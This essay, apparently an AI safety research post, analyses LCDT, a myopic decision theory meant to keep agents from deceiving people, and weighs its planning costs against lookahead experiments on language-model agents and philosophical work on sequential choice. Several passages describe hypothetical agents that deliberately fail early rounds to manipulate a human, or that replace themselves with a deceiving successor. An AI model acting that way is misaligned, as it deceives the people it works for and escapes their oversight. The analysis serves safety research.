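Shimi and Hubinger knew that LCDT allows some long-term plans, and they considered this a possible danger. In their example, an agent starts a paperclip factory because it expects, with some probability, that its later self will keep working on it. (Paperclips are a stock example in AI safety of a worthless goal that a powerful system might pursue regardless of the harm.) The agent is making the world easier for its later self to work in, not trying to influence that self, so under LCDT it counts this effect in full. In iterated imitation, by contrast, failing early helped the agent only because it changed what the human did.

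Shimi and Hubinger thought that a two-step plan would require a very specific prior, in which the agent strongly believes it will take the later action. But a weak belief is enough if the payoff is large. If starting the factory costs 2 and a finished factory is worth 10, the agent starts if it thinks the chance of finishing is above 20 per cent. If a finished factory is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Shimi and Hubinger suggested working out which priors allow such plans as a first step towards ruling them out.

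Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of LCDT that choosing the agent's prior over its own later decisions presents designers with a dilemma. If the agent assumes that it will do nothing after the present decision, and never revises this assumption, it won't start any plan that needs a second step. If it assumes instead that it will keep making decisions in much the same way as now, it takes the first step, confident that the next will follow.

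Byrnes saw a problem with both. He expects a capable system will need to reason in many steps and think about different aspects of a problem in different ways. An agent that assumes it will stop in a tenth of a second has no reason to think a problem through or gather background knowledge. But an agent that assumes it will carry on as before is planning for the long term again, which brings back much of what a myopic design was meant to avoid.

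Shimi agreed with this reading of the factory case, on the condition that no other agent stands between the robot's act and the factory. If the robot had to ask a builder to pour the foundations, it would see no point in asking. Shimi thought the worry about capability was fair if people expected an LCDT agent to solve problems directly rather than imitate other systems.

The lock and door examples suggest that Byrnes's more permissive prior restores less planning than it appears to. An agent that expects to keep deciding as it does now can be confident of finishing a plan only if it also expects to start it, because its later choices depend on the situation it finds. If it doesn't expect to build the factory, it won't expect to work there later. So the agent may continue with familiar projects, whose next steps it expects anyway, but fail to begin an unfamiliar one that would be better.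 And since no prior makes information worth paying for, the agent could build the factory but would never pay for a survey of the ground first.

Deciding which events count as decisions is also difficult. If each step of the agent's reasoning is a decision, LCDT gives the agent no reason to pursue a line of thought whose only use is to guide the next one. Designers could avoid this by treating reasoning and learning as ordinary computation outside the decision rule. Training would then have to supply most of the agent's ability to plan. But LCDT would not govern this reasoning and learning, so the argument that LCDT prevents deception would not cover them.

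### Standard multi-step tasks

Machine learning researchers usually test agents on tasks where each action changes the situation the agent faces next and the goal is to maximize total discounted reward. Holtman noted that Shimi and Hubinger's test problems mostly omit such tasks. He wrote that LCDT would produce an agent with "a hugely impaired planning ability" on these tasks, and that the degree of impairment would depend partly on the prior.

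He had earlier remarked that LCDT could perform very well when a sensor supplies the reward, but he limited that comment's safety analysis to the agent's influence on others. He couldn't easily see how to extend Shimi and Hubinger's treatment of self-modification to an agent that makes several decisions over time. Once the agent's own later decisions count as decisions, a sensor doesn't help much, because the reward still depends on what the agent does next, even if it no longer depends on any person.

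Holtman's verdict is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the calculations above mostly support it. They also suggest that an LCDT agent could cope in a maze with no costs or hazards. With an even prior, it would judge each step by its chance of reaching the exit if it wandered at random from there. Squares nearer the exit usually score better, so the agent would tend to head the right way. It would do much worse than a CDT agent if the maze had a cliff, or a map for sale at the entrance.

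Holtman also suggested building the agent's planning model by cutting the arrows out of a later decision, rather than the arrows into it, and adding a new variable that forecasts the later act. The forecast could draw on earlier events, which might make it more accurate. In the lock example, an agent that had just read the right combination on the wall could reasonably expect to use it, so $q$ would be high. But the forecast would have to ignore the present act, or it would restore the influence that LCDT is designed to remove. It therefore couldn't give the agent a reason to look behind a door.

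Designers would have less reason to accept these losses if other methods suppressed deception equally well. Holtman thought that time-limited myopia and very steep discounting were about as useful as LCDT for this purpose, and about as imperfect. However, they impair different kinds of plans. An agent that looks two steps ahead opens the two-dial lock correctly and pays to look behind the door, but it won't start building a factory that takes a year to finish. An LCDT agent might start the factory, but it won't pay to look behind the door, even though looking would help it a moment later. The two-step agent seems more useful for most work, although two steps could also be enough for a simple deception.

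### First steps that change later options

In the lock, the agent can turn the second dial either way, whatever it did with the first. But many first steps are useful because they create a new option. Byrnes asked how LCDT could handle this when the options are someone else's, since the agent has to treat a person's decision as independent of its own even though the person's possible actions depend on what the agent has just done.

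Shimi answered that the agent averages over the person's possible sets of options, just as it averages over the person's choices. The person already has some expectation of what the agent will do, and the agent assumes it cannot change what follows from that expectation. Collman raised the burned kite in response.

Suppose the agent assigns a 10 per cent probability to its burning the kite. While the kite exists, its owner can steer it left, steer it right or gesticulate angrily. If the kite burns, the owner can only gesticulate. The agent therefore starts with a 90 per cent probability that the owner has all three options. LCDT requires it to keep that probability unchanged even while it considers burning the kite, so it seems the agent must believe that burning the kite does nothing.

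Collman thought this was worse than ignoring an influence on somebody's choice. An agent can consistently assume that a person will choose the same thing whatever the agent does, because that only requires an odd belief about how the person thinks, but it cannot consistently assume that the person still has options it has just destroyed. Almost any act that has consequences will also alter some agent's later options, if only slightly, so an agent that influences no other agent would seem to influence nothing.

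Collman saw two ways to avoid this problem. The agent could believe that none of its acts have any effect, but then it would have no reason to prefer one act to another. Or it could use an incoherent model, in which somebody is still flying the burned kite. Hubinger was willing to accept such a model.

Shimi did not think the model was incoherent. By the time the agent chooses, it has already drawn up and cut the causal graph for the task, and it uses only that graph, which doesn't contain the knowledge that would expose the cut. Byrnes compared this with the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so that smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. An LCDT agent can likewise expect a burned kite and an owner who isn't steering it to go together, while denying that the first causes the second. But Byrnes noted that the kite's causal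 diagram is wildly implausible, unlike the smoking lesion's.

Holtman gave the most useful reply. He shared Collman's concern that a bad model could lead to bad choices, partly because the cut can give a learned model combinations that were absent from its training data, and its predictions for those may be worthless. But he saw coherence as a matter of degree, and his picture of the owner miming suggests a way to draw the graph that avoids Collman's conclusion. The owner can always *try* to steer left. Burning the kite changes what the attempt achieves, and LCDT does not cut that kind of effect.

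The way the graph is drawn matters just as much for the agent's own plans. Suppose a locked box contains a prize worth 10, and fetching the key costs 1. The agent thinks it is 50 per cent likely to fetch the key, and its later self will go for the box if and only if it has the key. Here are two ways to draw the graph:

| How the graph represents the later choice | Value of fetching the key | Value of not fetching it |
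|---|---|---|
| The agent can always try the box, but the attempt fails without the key | 4 | 0 |
| The agent can choose "open the box" only if it has the key | 4 | 5 |

With the first graph, the agent expects to try the box with probability 0.5 whether or not it has the key. Trying works only with the key, so the agent fetches it. With the second graph, the agent expects to *open* the box with probability 0.5 whether or not it has the key, so fetching the key seems a waste of effort and the agent stays where it is. With either graph, a CDT agent gets 9 for fetching the key and 0 for staying.

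Collman had noticed this sort of dependence in the kite example. In one graph, the kite might exist if nobody burned it, and in another, if its owner can fly it. In the real world the two conditions should both hold or both fail, but after the cut they give different answers. He made the same point about his self-deleting agent. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks attractive. If the arrow runs through the amount of memory the agent's future self takes up, and that amount counts as part of an agent, deletion looks useless.

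To remove the inconsistency, Collman suggested placing a new variable directly after the agent's decision to predict how the decision changes other agents' options. The act's consequences would pass through this variable, and the graph would treat it as part of an agent, so LCDT would cut the link into it. The agent would then have a consistent model in which its attempt to burn the kite fails. Collman worried that the agent would also believe its acts do almost nothing, and the example of the key supports this worry. If the key works by changing the agent's own options, the cut removes that effect, and the agent does not fetch the key under any prior.

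It is therefore better for planning to represent every option as an attempt that may fail. This answers Collman's claim that an LCDT agent must think it influences nothing. Representing options this way is easy in a made-up example, but a system that learns its own model of the world may not do so. It also doesn't help with the two doors, where the agent can open either door from the start and only needs to know which one to open.

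### How much of the objection stands

Shimi thought the argument about the kite depended on whether a useful agent has to handle such cases. Shimi and Hubinger want LCDT to give an agent no incentive to change people's options, and an agent that only imitates another system doesn't need to change them. Collman replied that the agent will change people's options whether it needs to or not, because its actions have side effects.

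An agent that carries out tasks in the world constantly has to change its own options and knowledge, so the objection that LCDT removes multi-step planning is mostly right about such agents. The objection is too strong for fixed sequences, which an LCDT agent can sometimes complete if the steps take few resources and it already expects to take the later ones. But long tasks rarely go exactly as expected, and an agent that will never use resources to check its progress will often complete the wrong sequence.

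An obvious repair is to cut the links into other people's decisions but keep the links into the agent's own later decisions. The agent would then open the lock and pay to look behind the door, as a CDT agent does, and it would still see nothing to gain from misleading other people. But it would again have a reason to modify itself when that helped it reach its goals. For instance, it might replace itself with a faster successor that doesn't use LCDT, and nothing would stop the successor from deceiving people.

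Collman suggested a related idea that might limit this risk. Each LCDT agent would have a level and would keep its links only to LCDT agents at higher levels, so any agent it meant to influence would be under a similar restriction. He was thinking of agents that an LCDT system might create inside a simulation, but the rule could in principle also cover an agent's later selves. Collman was far from sure that it would work. An agent indifferent to its influence on ordinary agents has no reason to avoid creating one by accident.

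## What short lookahead costs language-model agents

The reader who objected that LCDT removes multi-step planning also thought an agent without such planning would be fairly useless. Researchers can test that second claim on language-model agents, in which a language model picks one action after another. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compares agents that judge only the next action with agents that look a few actions further ahead.

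### Scoring the next step

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can reason well about each step and still plan badly. Under what they call a step-wise greedy policy, an agent in state $s$ scores each available action $a$ with $\hat u(s,a)$ and takes the highest-scoring one. They think the usual step-by-step reasoning of language models amounts to such a policy. A planning agent instead simulates what would follow each action and adds up the rewards along the way.

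Suppose action A scores higher than action B, but A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The greedy agent takes A and misses the reward, however large $M$ is. An agent that simulates one more step takes B.

Considering more options doesn't solve this. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial paths and drops those with the lowest scores so far. If it keeps eight paths, nine dead ends with higher early scores are enough to push out the path that leads to $M$ before the search detects the reward.

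These proofs depend on a score that leaves out the future, but Wang and colleagues allow the score to be any number. If it equalled the total reward the agent could still collect after each action, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. So choosing one step at a time isn't a problem in itself. Similarly, a chess player who judged every position perfectly would never need to calculate ahead. How badly a greedy language-model agent does depends on how well its judgement of the next step accounts for what comes later.

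### Prizes just out of sight

A planning agent has a similar problem if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment full of wrong choices that look as good as the right ones within the agent's lookahead.

Suppose an agent in a building reaches a fork and has to go left or right. Both corridors lead to the next fork, and the agent can't turn back once it enters one. Both are empty for three steps. On the fourth step, the right-hand corridor has a prize worth 1 and the left-hand one has nothing. The agent counts only the rewards of its next three steps, so it values the two corridors equally at the fork. It goes left because of some irrelevant preference, perhaps for better lighting.

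Each fork takes four steps, so 21 steps allow five forks, with one step left over. A far-sighted agent goes right every time and collects 5, while the short-sighted agent collects nothing. The prize would have come into view one step after a right turn, but by then the short-sighted agent is already in the wrong corridor. Looking four steps ahead would have been enough for it to collect all five prizes.

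In general, with $H$ steps, a lookahead of $k$ and a largest single reward of $R_{\max}$, there are environments in which the short-sighted agent loses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps, that is 10 prizes for a lookahead of one, 5 for a lookahead of three and 2 for a lookahead of nine. The loss doesn't reach zero until the agent looks 20 steps ahead.

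This is a worst case, and it depends heavily on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would collect 2.5 prizes on average. But the short-sighted agent can fail even without ties. If the left-hand corridor at each fork offered 0.01 at its entrance, the agent would strictly prefer it and leave the building with 0.05. Small immediate rewards like this are common, but real environments usually offer some clues to large rewards, and few hide every one exactly one step beyond what the agent can see.

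An LCDT agent would collect all five prizes. Its lookahead has no time limit, so it takes the end of each corridor into account, and each prize depends on a single choice. It treats its choices at later forks as fixed, but this does no harm, whatever its prior is, because those choices don't affect the prize ahead. It would have trouble only if it also had to choose correctly inside the corridor, as with the later dials of the lock. The theorem is therefore evidence against time-limited myopia but almost no evidence about LCDT.

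### Looking up answers in a graph of facts

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a large network of facts that links people, places and things. For example, to find which university a film's director attended, the agent could go from the film to its director and then to the university. A link from the film to a university where the crew shot some scenes would lead to the wrong university, though it might look more relevant at first because the question mentions a university.

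The researchers gave the agent a piece of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so that any failure would come from how the agent chose its moves. They tested four models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in two existing programs for navigating such graphs, and compared four ways of choosing:

- The one-step agent takes the move with the highest immediate score.
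- Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, ranked by the same kind of score.
- The lookahead agent adds the score of the following move, which it assumes it will choose greedily.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 possible continuations, up to three moves deep. A language model compares whole paths, and each path's rating counts towards every move on it. The agent makes the best first move, then plans again from its new position.

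The first three rows below show the percentage of questions answered correctly in three standard collections, averaged over models and programs. The last two rows cover all three collections.

| | One step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| Falls into a trap on the first move | 55.6 | 71.9 | 23.6 | 17.8 |
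| Still finds the answer after a first mistake | 5.4 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 29.7 |

Considering one more move ahead raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and FLARE raised it by 11 to 12. The smallest model with FLARE beat a GPT-4o agent that chose one step at a time in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 points of it in the sixth.

A trap here is a first move that scores well immediately but cuts off the answer or makes the path to it much longer. Wang and colleagues identified traps using the same score that the one-step agent maximises, so unsurprisingly this agent often chose them. In a more informative test, which did not include FLARE, they fixed the first move for the one-step, beam-search and lookahead agents. The three did equally well when forced to start correctly, and all failed when forced into a trap. Most of the lookahead agent's advantage therefore came from its first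 move.

The researchers also read 50 failed attempts for each method and collection. The one-step and beam-search agents failed mostly because of an early mistake that looked like a good choice. FLARE made fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of its failures came from looping or stopping too soon.

It is harder to tell how much of FLARE's advantage comes from looking further ahead, because it also evaluates options differently from the simple lookahead agent, by rating whole paths against each other. FLARE also uses more computation, although the other methods levelled off at lower accuracy when given more.

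The one-step agents still answered between three fifths and four fifths of the questions, but the tasks were short. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two moves, and ComplexWebQuestions typically needs two to four, so a lookahead of two or three moves covers most of the task. The experiments show that a short lookahead helps on short tasks, but they don't measure how an agent with the same lookahead would perform on a task of several hundred steps.

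They also provide little evidence about LCDT. Moves in the graph carry no penalty and the agent can see where every link goes, so it never has to give anything up to get information. LCDT does worst when that tradeoff is required. With a uniform prior over its later moves, an LCDT agent would avoid any first move that made the answer unreachable, because the alternatives would leave at least some chance of reaching it.

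### Foresight from training

Wang and colleagues ran a second test in ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent uses text commands to find and manipulate objects. Some actions that look sensible make the goal impossible to reach. An agent using ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded on 61.3 per cent of the tasks. The success rate was 66.7 per cent with beam search and 77.8 per cent with FLARE.

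An agent trained by reinforcement learning, and allowed to reason before acting, scored 77.4 per cent without any search during the task. The paper presents FLARE as the winner, but FLARE's lead of 0.4 points is less than one task out of the 200 used to evaluate each method. Training seems to have given this agent about as much useful foresight as FLARE gets from simulating the future.

That weakens the paper's general claim that reasoning is not planning, but it does little to help someone who wants a myopic agent. This kind of training rewards an agent for the outcome of a whole task, so the model learns which early actions tend to lead to success later. The agent can then pursue a distant goal even if it chooses its next action without any visible search.

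The one-step agents in these experiments were trying to reach the answer but misjudged which move would lead to it. A time-limited myopic agent might judge the moves correctly and still give the answer no weight because it comes too late. Both agents would go left at the fork, but better predictions would help only the one-step agent reach the answer.

### Work that takes hours

Agents now take on tasks much longer than looking up a fact. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation organisation METR tracks agents' capabilities, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks, mostly in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

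METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system. Such work needs a contingent plan, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Agents do less well on ordinary work, but they have been improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

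Agents are much less impressive when the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on benchmarks like METR's, estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and nine minutes long inside Google.

If agents made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, an agent that completed 80 per cent of 16-minute tasks would complete only about 8 per cent of three-hour ones. OpenAI's figure for tasks of about that length is 46 per cent. Agents may recover from many of their mistakes, unlike the one-step agents in the graph. Some long tasks may also be easy for them. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so success clearly depends a lot on the task.

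Many of these agents do no explicit search. METR runs some of its tests with ReAct, which Wang and colleagues class as having no lookahead. If current models had no lookahead, they should do very badly at debugging tasks that take hours. The most likely explanation for why they don't is that they now look ahead in their reasoning, or have learned from training which early steps are worth taking.

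An agent that gave no weight to anything beyond its next few actions would struggle with this work even if it predicted the later steps perfectly. Reading unfamiliar code, reproducing a fault and writing a test all take time now, and their benefits come much later. The agent would skip them unless an overseer rewarded each one for its expected long-run effect, so "fairly useless" seems about right for long projects.

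Short lookahead is less of a handicap in work that mostly calls for prompt reactions. In one breakdown by type of work, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A short-sighted agent could probably do a fair amount of the monitoring, since much of it consists of noticing problems and reporting them.

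## Professor Procrastinate: predicting later choices or choosing them now

The objection that LCDT removes multi-step planning assumes that an agent plans by predicting its own later choices. But people also plan by deciding now what they will do later. Philosophers and economists have long argued about which of these a rational agent should do, often using examples of people who don't do what they plan.

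### What the professor would do and what he could do

The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the best-known example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a much-discussed version in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has plenty of time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never write the review, even though nothing prevents him. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5 because the editor will find a less suitable reviewer, and accepting without writing is worth 0.

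Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Accepting would lead to 0, so they think the professor ought to decline. Possibilists think an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action he could follow. The professor could accept and then write, so they think he ought to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, the two sides can agree about everything the professor is able to do. They disagree about which of those things count as options when he answers the editor.

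The main complaint against actualism is that it lets people off too easily, since the professor's own avoidable laziness excuses him from the job. The main complaint against possibilism is that it requires him to accept, and accepting would bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew him well would surely advise him to decline. Possibilists reply that good advice need not be true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. The child ought to turn right because hundreds of lives depend on it, but nobody should tell him to.

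Actualism also seems to lead to a contradiction. Declining is better than accepting, so the professor ought to decline. But accepting and then writing is better than declining, so he ought to do that too, and he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), answer that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would lose his reason to decline.

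*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) includes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter also separate evaluating options from selecting them. If the professor is deciding whether to accept, he compares accepting, which is worth 0, with declining. If he is choosing a whole course of action, he can also consider accepting and writing, which is worth 10.

Smith came to think that the professor lacks the relevant kind of ability to write the review. He could take each step towards it when he came to it. But whatever he intends today, he will put the work off, so he can't ensure today that he will write. Telling him to accept and write would therefore be of no practical use. Similarly, when an agent plans, choosing a later act now achieves something only if the later self will then do it.

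Both sides usually assume there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a middle position that allows for an open future. A decision theorist can handle the uncertainty by assigning probability $p$ to his writing if he accepts. Accepting is then worth $10p$, and he should accept if $p$ is above 0.5.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists usually explain such failures by a change in preferences. Today the professor wants to write the review, but once the book is on his desk he will prefer to do something else. Robert Strotz described this kind of inconsistency in 1955, and Peter Hammond developed the analysis in the 1970s.

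A naive planner picks the plan it now prefers and takes the first step without asking whether it will want to take the next. The naive professor accepts and never writes. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choice and treats it as given, so the sophisticated professor predicts that he won't write and declines. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it. The resolute professor accepts, then writes because that was the plan. It is hard to explain why he would do so when he no longer wants to.

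The philosopher Schwarz remarks in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that almost everyone finds the sophisticated approach more reasonable than the naive one. But people don't seem to behave that way. In an experiment that John Hey and Gianna Lotito report in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

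Unlike all of these, an LCDT professor gives writing the same probability $p$ whether he accepts or declines. He gets $p$ by averaging over his prior for accepting and declining. Procrastinate won't write in either case, so $p$ is 0 and he declines. But if a reliable colleague always writes the reviews she accepts and never writes any others, her $p$ is her prior probability of accepting. If that is 0.3, she values accepting at only 3 and turns down a review she would certainly have finished.

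| | Procrastinate gets | The reliable colleague gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 10 |
| Resolute | 10 | 10 |
| LCDT, with a 0.3 prior probability of accepting | 5 | 5 |

The fixed prior can also make an agent too confident. Suppose a third professor enjoys writing only when nobody expects it, so he would write the review if he declined but not if he accepted. Declining is worth 5 to him whether or not he writes. If his prior probability of declining is 0.8, then $p$ is also 0.8 and accepting seems to be worth 8. He accepts and gets 0. A sophisticated planner would have declined, because it uses the probability of writing *if it accepts*, whereas LCDT averages over accepting and declining.

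### Planning without self-prediction

The naive planner does badly only when its later self wants something different. With the reliable colleague's preferences, it does as well as the sophisticated planner without predicting its own choices. This suggests that an agent can plan without self-influence when its preferences stay the same.

The agent can treat its later act as a variable that it sets now, just like its present act. It looks for the pair of acts with the highest value,

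$$\max_{a_1,a_2} U(a_1,a_2),$$

takes the first act of that pair, and plans again when the next choice comes. The term $P(a_2\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))$, which carries the self-influence in CDT's two-step formula, doesn't appear. For the student with the textbook, the best pair is to borrow the book and study, so she borrows it.

Backward induction works back from the last step, computing $\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}U(a_1,a_2)$. The largest number in a table is the same whether one searches row by row or all at once, so backward induction finds the same plan as choosing both actions together, apart from ties.

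The reply works for contingent plans too. If the agent will observe something, $e$, between the two acts, it sets a rule $f$ that assigns a later act to each possible observation. Then

$$\max_{a_1,f}\sum_e P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))\,U(a_1,e,f(e))=\max_{a_1}\sum_e P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))\,\max_{a_2}U(a_1,e,a_2),$$

because the agent can choose the best response to each observation separately. So this planner pays to look before it opens one of the two doors, which no prior could persuade an LCDT agent to do.

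This requires stable preferences, since otherwise the later self may not want to do what the plan assigns it. The agent also has to predict correctly what it will be able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can fail to do the best thing because they are ignorant or clumsy, as well as because they are weak-willed. An agent with unsteady legs that sets "walk straight" as its next act will step onto a narrow bridge and fall off. It needs to treat its stumbling as a fact about the world, like the wind, and plan around it.

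The reply also partly separates planning from self-modification, because a planner that sets its later acts now has no reason to buy control over them, though it may well have a reason to change itself in other ways. Suppose Procrastinate could buy a device that forces him to finish the review. If he is sophisticated, he will pay up to 5 for it, because it raises his outcome from 5 to 10. A planner that sets its later acts now has no use for the device, because it already assumes that it will write. It would still value an upgrade that let it write better reviews, since this would make better plans available.

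### The same planner fails on purpose

Restoring planning in this way also restores the behaviour LCDT is meant to prevent. In iterated imitation, failing the early rounds to secure a match at the end is worth 10, and matching honestly is worth 8. A planner that compares whole sequences of answers therefore fails the early rounds on purpose, as an ordinary CDT agent does. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* calls this the deceptive choice. The planner makes it without predicting any of its own decisions, because it only needs to predict how the human will react.

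Designers could still cut this planner's influence on other people's decisions, and it would then match in every early round. In this problem, cutting the agent's influence on the human's decision provides all the protection. Also cutting its influence on its own later choices adds nothing.

### Can anyone choose a later act now?

The professor can decide today to write the review next month, but he can't write it today. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's only options are the decisions they can make at present. He asks what people ought to do given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. He requires that people be able to take their options, that they believe they can, and that their options depend only on their beliefs and desires.

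The last requirement excludes many ordinary acts. Suppose Jane can wade across a creek, but a double with exactly the same beliefs and desires cannot wade across a similar one. If crossing were an option only for Jane, neither woman could tell from her own state of mind what her options were. Hedden therefore counts *deciding* to cross as an option for both.

On this view, writing the review isn't one of Procrastinate's options when he answers the editor, so the claim that he ought to accept and write is false and can't conflict with the claim that he ought to decline. Hedden also concludes that a sequence of acts can't be rational or irrational, because nobody can ever choose one. He uses this against arguments that certain beliefs or preferences are irrational because they lead people into a series of choices that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends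 a similar view, on which a person at different times isn't in principle a single decision-maker.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects that Hedden's requirements leave nobody with any options. For any person at any moment, there could be a double in the same state of mind whom an unseen bus is about to kill. The double can't carry out anything, not even a decision, and so has no options. If options depend only on a person's state of mind, the original person has none either. Koon concludes that options must depend partly on the outside world, and that bodily movements can be options as well as decisions.

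That seems a serious problem for Hedden's claim that options depend only on what is in the mind, but less of a problem for his claim that they lie in the present. As Schwarz points out in a reply to Hedden, the philosopher David Lewis had already defined options as the most detailed descriptions of a person's present action that the person can make true at will. This definition doesn't limit options to mental acts, but it still excludes next month's review.

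So an agent that "sets" its later acts assumes control that it lacks, unless a single act can bind it to the whole plan. This assumption is harmless if the agent will later choose those acts anyway, which one would expect always to be true if its preferences are stable.

### Plans that CDT agents don't carry out

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz shows that it isn't always true for some forms of CDT, even if the agent's preferences never change and it learns nothing unexpected along the way. His examples all involve a predictor, so the agent's intention is evidence about what the predictor expected, and the best act can change as the agent makes up its mind. Schwarz therefore requires a choice to be stable, meaning that no alternative looks better once the agent expects to make that choice. If several choices are stable, the version of CDT he prefers picks the one with the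 highest expected payoff.

In one example, an agent chooses whether to press one button and, later, whether to press a second. A predictor whom the agent trusts completely has already set the payoffs based on what she expected the agent to do. If she expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If she expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

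Pressing only the first button isn't a stable plan, because an agent that intended it would see that pressing neither pays 3 dollars more. The only stable plan is to press both, which pays 10 dollars. But once the agent has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer an option. Stopping there is now stable and pays 12 dollars, so the agent abandons its plan and gains 2 dollars.

Abandoning a plan can also lose an agent money. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow in which an agent chooses one of three boxes and may then pay 60 dollars to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, 100 dollars in the next and a bill for 100 dollars in the remaining one. By CDT's reasoning, the next box is always worth 100 dollars more than the one in hand, so the agent swaps. If the predictor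 is infallible, the agent ends up with an empty box and has lost 60 dollars. The best plans all involve keeping the original box, which would have cost nothing.

Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons among a person's successive selves. Schwarz disagrees, because the selves all want the same total payoff, and he blames the outcome on a set-up that disfavours CDT agents. Evidential decision theorists would keep their box, but such cases don't show that they do better in general. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which they predictably do worse than causal decision theorists.

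Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz takes from a book by Arif Ahmed, makes the conflict between planning and acting especially clear. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains 100 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. The total payoffs in dollars are:

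| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one, bets she was right | 125 | −75 |
| Takes one, bets she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Takes both, bets she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Takes both, bets she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

An agent that has made a definite choice of boxes will bet that the predictor was right, because she nearly always is. If it knows this in advance, it can take one box and expect 125 dollars. But an agent that chooses its boxes and its bet together will never plan to bet on the predictor, because a different plan always pays more. Whatever she predicted, taking one box and betting on her pays 50 dollars less than taking both and betting against her, and taking both and betting on her pays 50 dollars less than taking one and betting against her.

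Schwarz then lets the agent toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how it lands. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth 75 dollars on average. Under the version of CDT he prefers, an agent that makes one choice at a time earns about 125 dollars, about 50 more than it would by planning. Schwarz explains that the agent can't control its later bet when it chooses the boxes, and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. LCDT also treats them that way, but it ignores the agent's influence on them.

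An agent that plans without predicting itself would also do badly in a case from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A predictor offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, of which the agent may buy at most one. She has put 3 dollars in each box that she expected the agent not to buy. At least one box must seem to have an even chance of containing the money, so an agent that goes by its beliefs before deliberating sees an expected profit of at least 50 cents. It buys that box and usually finds it empty. A sophisticated agent that foresees this will pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer. An agent that values the later purchase as if it were setting it now still sees a profit, so it keeps its 20 cents and then usually loses a dollar. (Schwarz denies that buying a box is rational under CDT in the first place, because the choice isn't stable.)

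These results matter little for ordinary tasks. Schwarz proves that every step of a stable plan remains a stable choice as the agent carries it out, if the agent is certain what it would do after each possible first act and nothing unexpected happens on the way. He also makes a more technical assumption about how the agent reasons about acts it doesn't take. Under these conditions, a form of CDT that permits any stable choice can follow the plan to the end. In the lock and two-door cases, nobody arranged anything according to a forecast of the agent's choices, so planning all at once and planning step by step give the same result. But developers who test copies of an AI system before they give it a choice may be able to predict what it will choose quite well.

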